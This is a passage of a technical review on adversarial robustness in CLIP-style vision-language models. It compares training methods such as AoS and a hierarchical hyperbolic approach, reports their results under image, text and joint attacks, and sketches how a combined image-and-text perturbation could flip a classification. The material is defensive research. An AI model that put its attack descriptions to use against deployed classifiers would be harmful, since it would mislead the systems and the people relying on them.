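Two related methods from overlapping research groups perturb text during training, mainly to improve robustness to image attacks. Both use PGD to make tiny changes to the vectors that enter the text encoder, much like the variant of APT that perturbs the learned prompt. Both methods change only the vectors for the words around the class name.

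AoS (alignment of subspaces), which Dong, Koniusz and colleagues presented at a 2025 conference, replaces the usual single image and single sentence with sets:

1. Make 20 altered copies of each training image.
2. Collect 20 rewordings of "This is a photo of a [class]" from ChatGPT-4o, and 20 sentences that deny it, such as "There is no [class] in this photo".
3. Find the few directions in which the embeddings of each set mainly vary. Together these directions define a subspace, just as two directions define a plane.
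4. Attack the images and prompts together for three steps, with one shared perturbation for each set of images and another for the prompts.
5. Train the image encoder to bring the images' subspace towards that of the right class's prompts, and away from those of the other classes and the denials.

Another term moves the attacked subspaces towards the clean ones. The argument for subspaces is that aligning two planes also aligns points that no one sampled. For example, a rewording that is not among ChatGPT-4o's 20 may still lie close to the plane they define.

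In practice, AoS approximates each subspace with

ψ(Σ) = I − (I − Σ)^η

where Σ is a matrix describing how the embeddings in a set vary, I is the identity matrix and η is a large whole number. If one direction has strength 0.5 in Σ and another 0.01, then with η = 10 their strengths become 0.999 and 0.096. The formula thus keeps the strong directions at nearly equal weight and suppresses the weak ones. It is faster and more stable in training than computing the directions exactly.

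After training on ImageNet at 1/255, AoS averaged 61.7% accuracy on clean images and 42.2% under AutoAttack across ImageNet and 14 other datasets. Among the older methods, FARE had the best clean accuracy (59.7%) and PMG-AFT had the best robust accuracy (38.1%). When training and testing used 4/255, AoS's lead under AutoAttack shrank to 0.6 points (14.1% against FARE's 13.4%).

These gains are hard to attribute to the text. Dong and colleagues varied the numbers of image copies and prompts together, and their main ablation doesn't include a version that leaves out only the text perturbation.

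*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a tree of categories instead. A fox is also a canine, a carnivore and an animal, and an attack may try to change any of these answers. TeCoA trains only against mistakes at the lowest level of the tree.

The new method trains on the lowest level and five levels above it:

L = Σₗ (1 − l/6) · Lₗ

Lₗ is the cross-entropy loss at level l. The original class names, at level 0, have a weight of 1, and the most general categories, at level 5, have a weight of 1/6. A single perturbation has to raise the whole sum. There are no photographs of "carnivore" in general, so the method averages the embeddings of the carnivores in each batch.

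It also moves the embeddings into hyperbolic space, a ball in which distances grow rapidly towards the edge. If the ball has radius 1, a point 50% of the way to the edge is 1.1 units from the centre, a point 90% of the way is 2.9 units, and a point 99% of the way is 5.3 units. General categories sit near the centre and specific ones near the edge, where there is more room to separate them.

On the same 15 datasets, the hierarchical method scored 62.1% on clean images and 42.7% under AutoAttack, half a point above AoS on both. It took about a third longer to train than TeCoA, while AoS took more than twice as long as TeCoA. Extending the attack from the lowest level to the whole tree raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 40.2% to 42.7%. But a simple version of the tree in ordinary space scored 38.2%, barely above TeCoA's 37.6%, and the best-tuned version reached 39.9%. The curved space therefore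 seems to matter more than the category names.

### Text-only and joint attacks on these methods

Both groups also tested their models against BERT-Attack and Co-Attack. The table gives averages over the 15 datasets, with the image attack at 1/255.

| Method | Clean | Image attack (PGD) | Text attack (BERT-Attack) | Joint attack (Co-Attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 52.6% | 38.9% | 36.2% | 25.9% |
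| PMG-AFT | 57.4% | 39.7% | 37.3% | 27.0% |
| FARE | 59.7% | 37.9% | 35.8% | 25.1% |
| AoS | 61.7% | 43.9% | 40.8% | 30.2% |
| Hierarchical method | 62.1% | 44.3% | 41.8% | 31.8% |

The hierarchical method also led under a second text attack and a second joint attack, by similar margins.

TeCoA, PMG-AFT, FARE and AoS all use CLIP's original text encoder, and the hierarchical method changes only that encoder's last layer, so the differences in these results under text attack must come largely from the image encoders, especially from their clean accuracy. Under BERT-Attack, TeCoA kept about 69% of its clean accuracy, the hierarchical method 67% and AoS 66%. On this measure, neither new method resists text attacks better than TeCoA. The table also leaves out the original CLIP, which matters because Zhou and colleagues found that TeCoA was no better than the original under text attacks on unseen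 datasets.

The same problem affects a test with two black-box joint attacks, in which the attacker has no access to the model's weights. Under one of them, the hierarchical method scored 57.9% and TeCoA 52.1%. TeCoA's score was only half a point below its clean accuracy, so the attack was too weak to show much about robustness.

A more useful experiment removed the text perturbation from the hierarchical method's training. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points under BERT-Attack and by 0.9 points on clean images, under PGD and under Co-Attack. Perturbing the text during training therefore helps a little in all four cases, and only slightly more against BERT-Attack. This is unsurprising, since training alters the words around the class name, while BERT-Attack usually replaces the name itself.

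### Whether a robust text encoder helps against image attacks

LEAF's results are the clearest evidence that defending the text encoder does not protect against image attacks. The image and text encoders were trained separately, so changing only the text encoder isolates its effect, and accuracy under image attack stayed at 0.0%. An image attack leaves the text unaltered, and LEAF trains its encoder to give unaltered text nearly the same embedding as before, so the model compares the attacked image with almost the same text embeddings.

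MMCoA seems to support defending the text input as well, because it beat TeCoA by five points on attacked ImageNet images. But the text half of its loss, used alone, gave only 3.1% accuracy under image attack, so a robust text encoder is not enough by itself. In the same ablation, adding the text half to the image half raised accuracy from 32.6% to 46.6%, but this probably overstates the benefit, since TeCoA uses the same loss as the image half and scored 41.5% in the main comparison.

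Even the remaining five points may have little to do with attacked text. The text half of the loss also trains the model on clean images, and PMG-AFT and Comp-TGA had already shown that terms involving clean images can improve robustness. Zhou and colleagues did not include a fair control, which would train both encoders on attacked images with clean text and on clean images with clean text. If that model matched MMCoA under image attack, the altered words would not be contributing to that result.

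The hierarchical method's 0.9-point gain measures the effect of perturbed text more cleanly, because the rest of the training stayed the same. It is evidence that training with perturbed text can produce a slightly better model, but not that a robust text encoder protects against attacked images.

Where users supply the text, the text encoder needs its own defence, but two separately trained encoders may not be enough against a joint attack. Suppose the dog photograph's similarity to "dog" exceeds its similarity to "cat" by 0.04. If perturbing the image can reduce this gap by 0.03 and changing a character in the text can reduce it by 0.02, neither attack succeeds alone, but together they make CLIP choose "cat". Abad Rocamora and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test joint attacks. The obvious next experiment is to attack FARE's and LEAF's encoders together, refitting the image perturbation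 after each change to the text.
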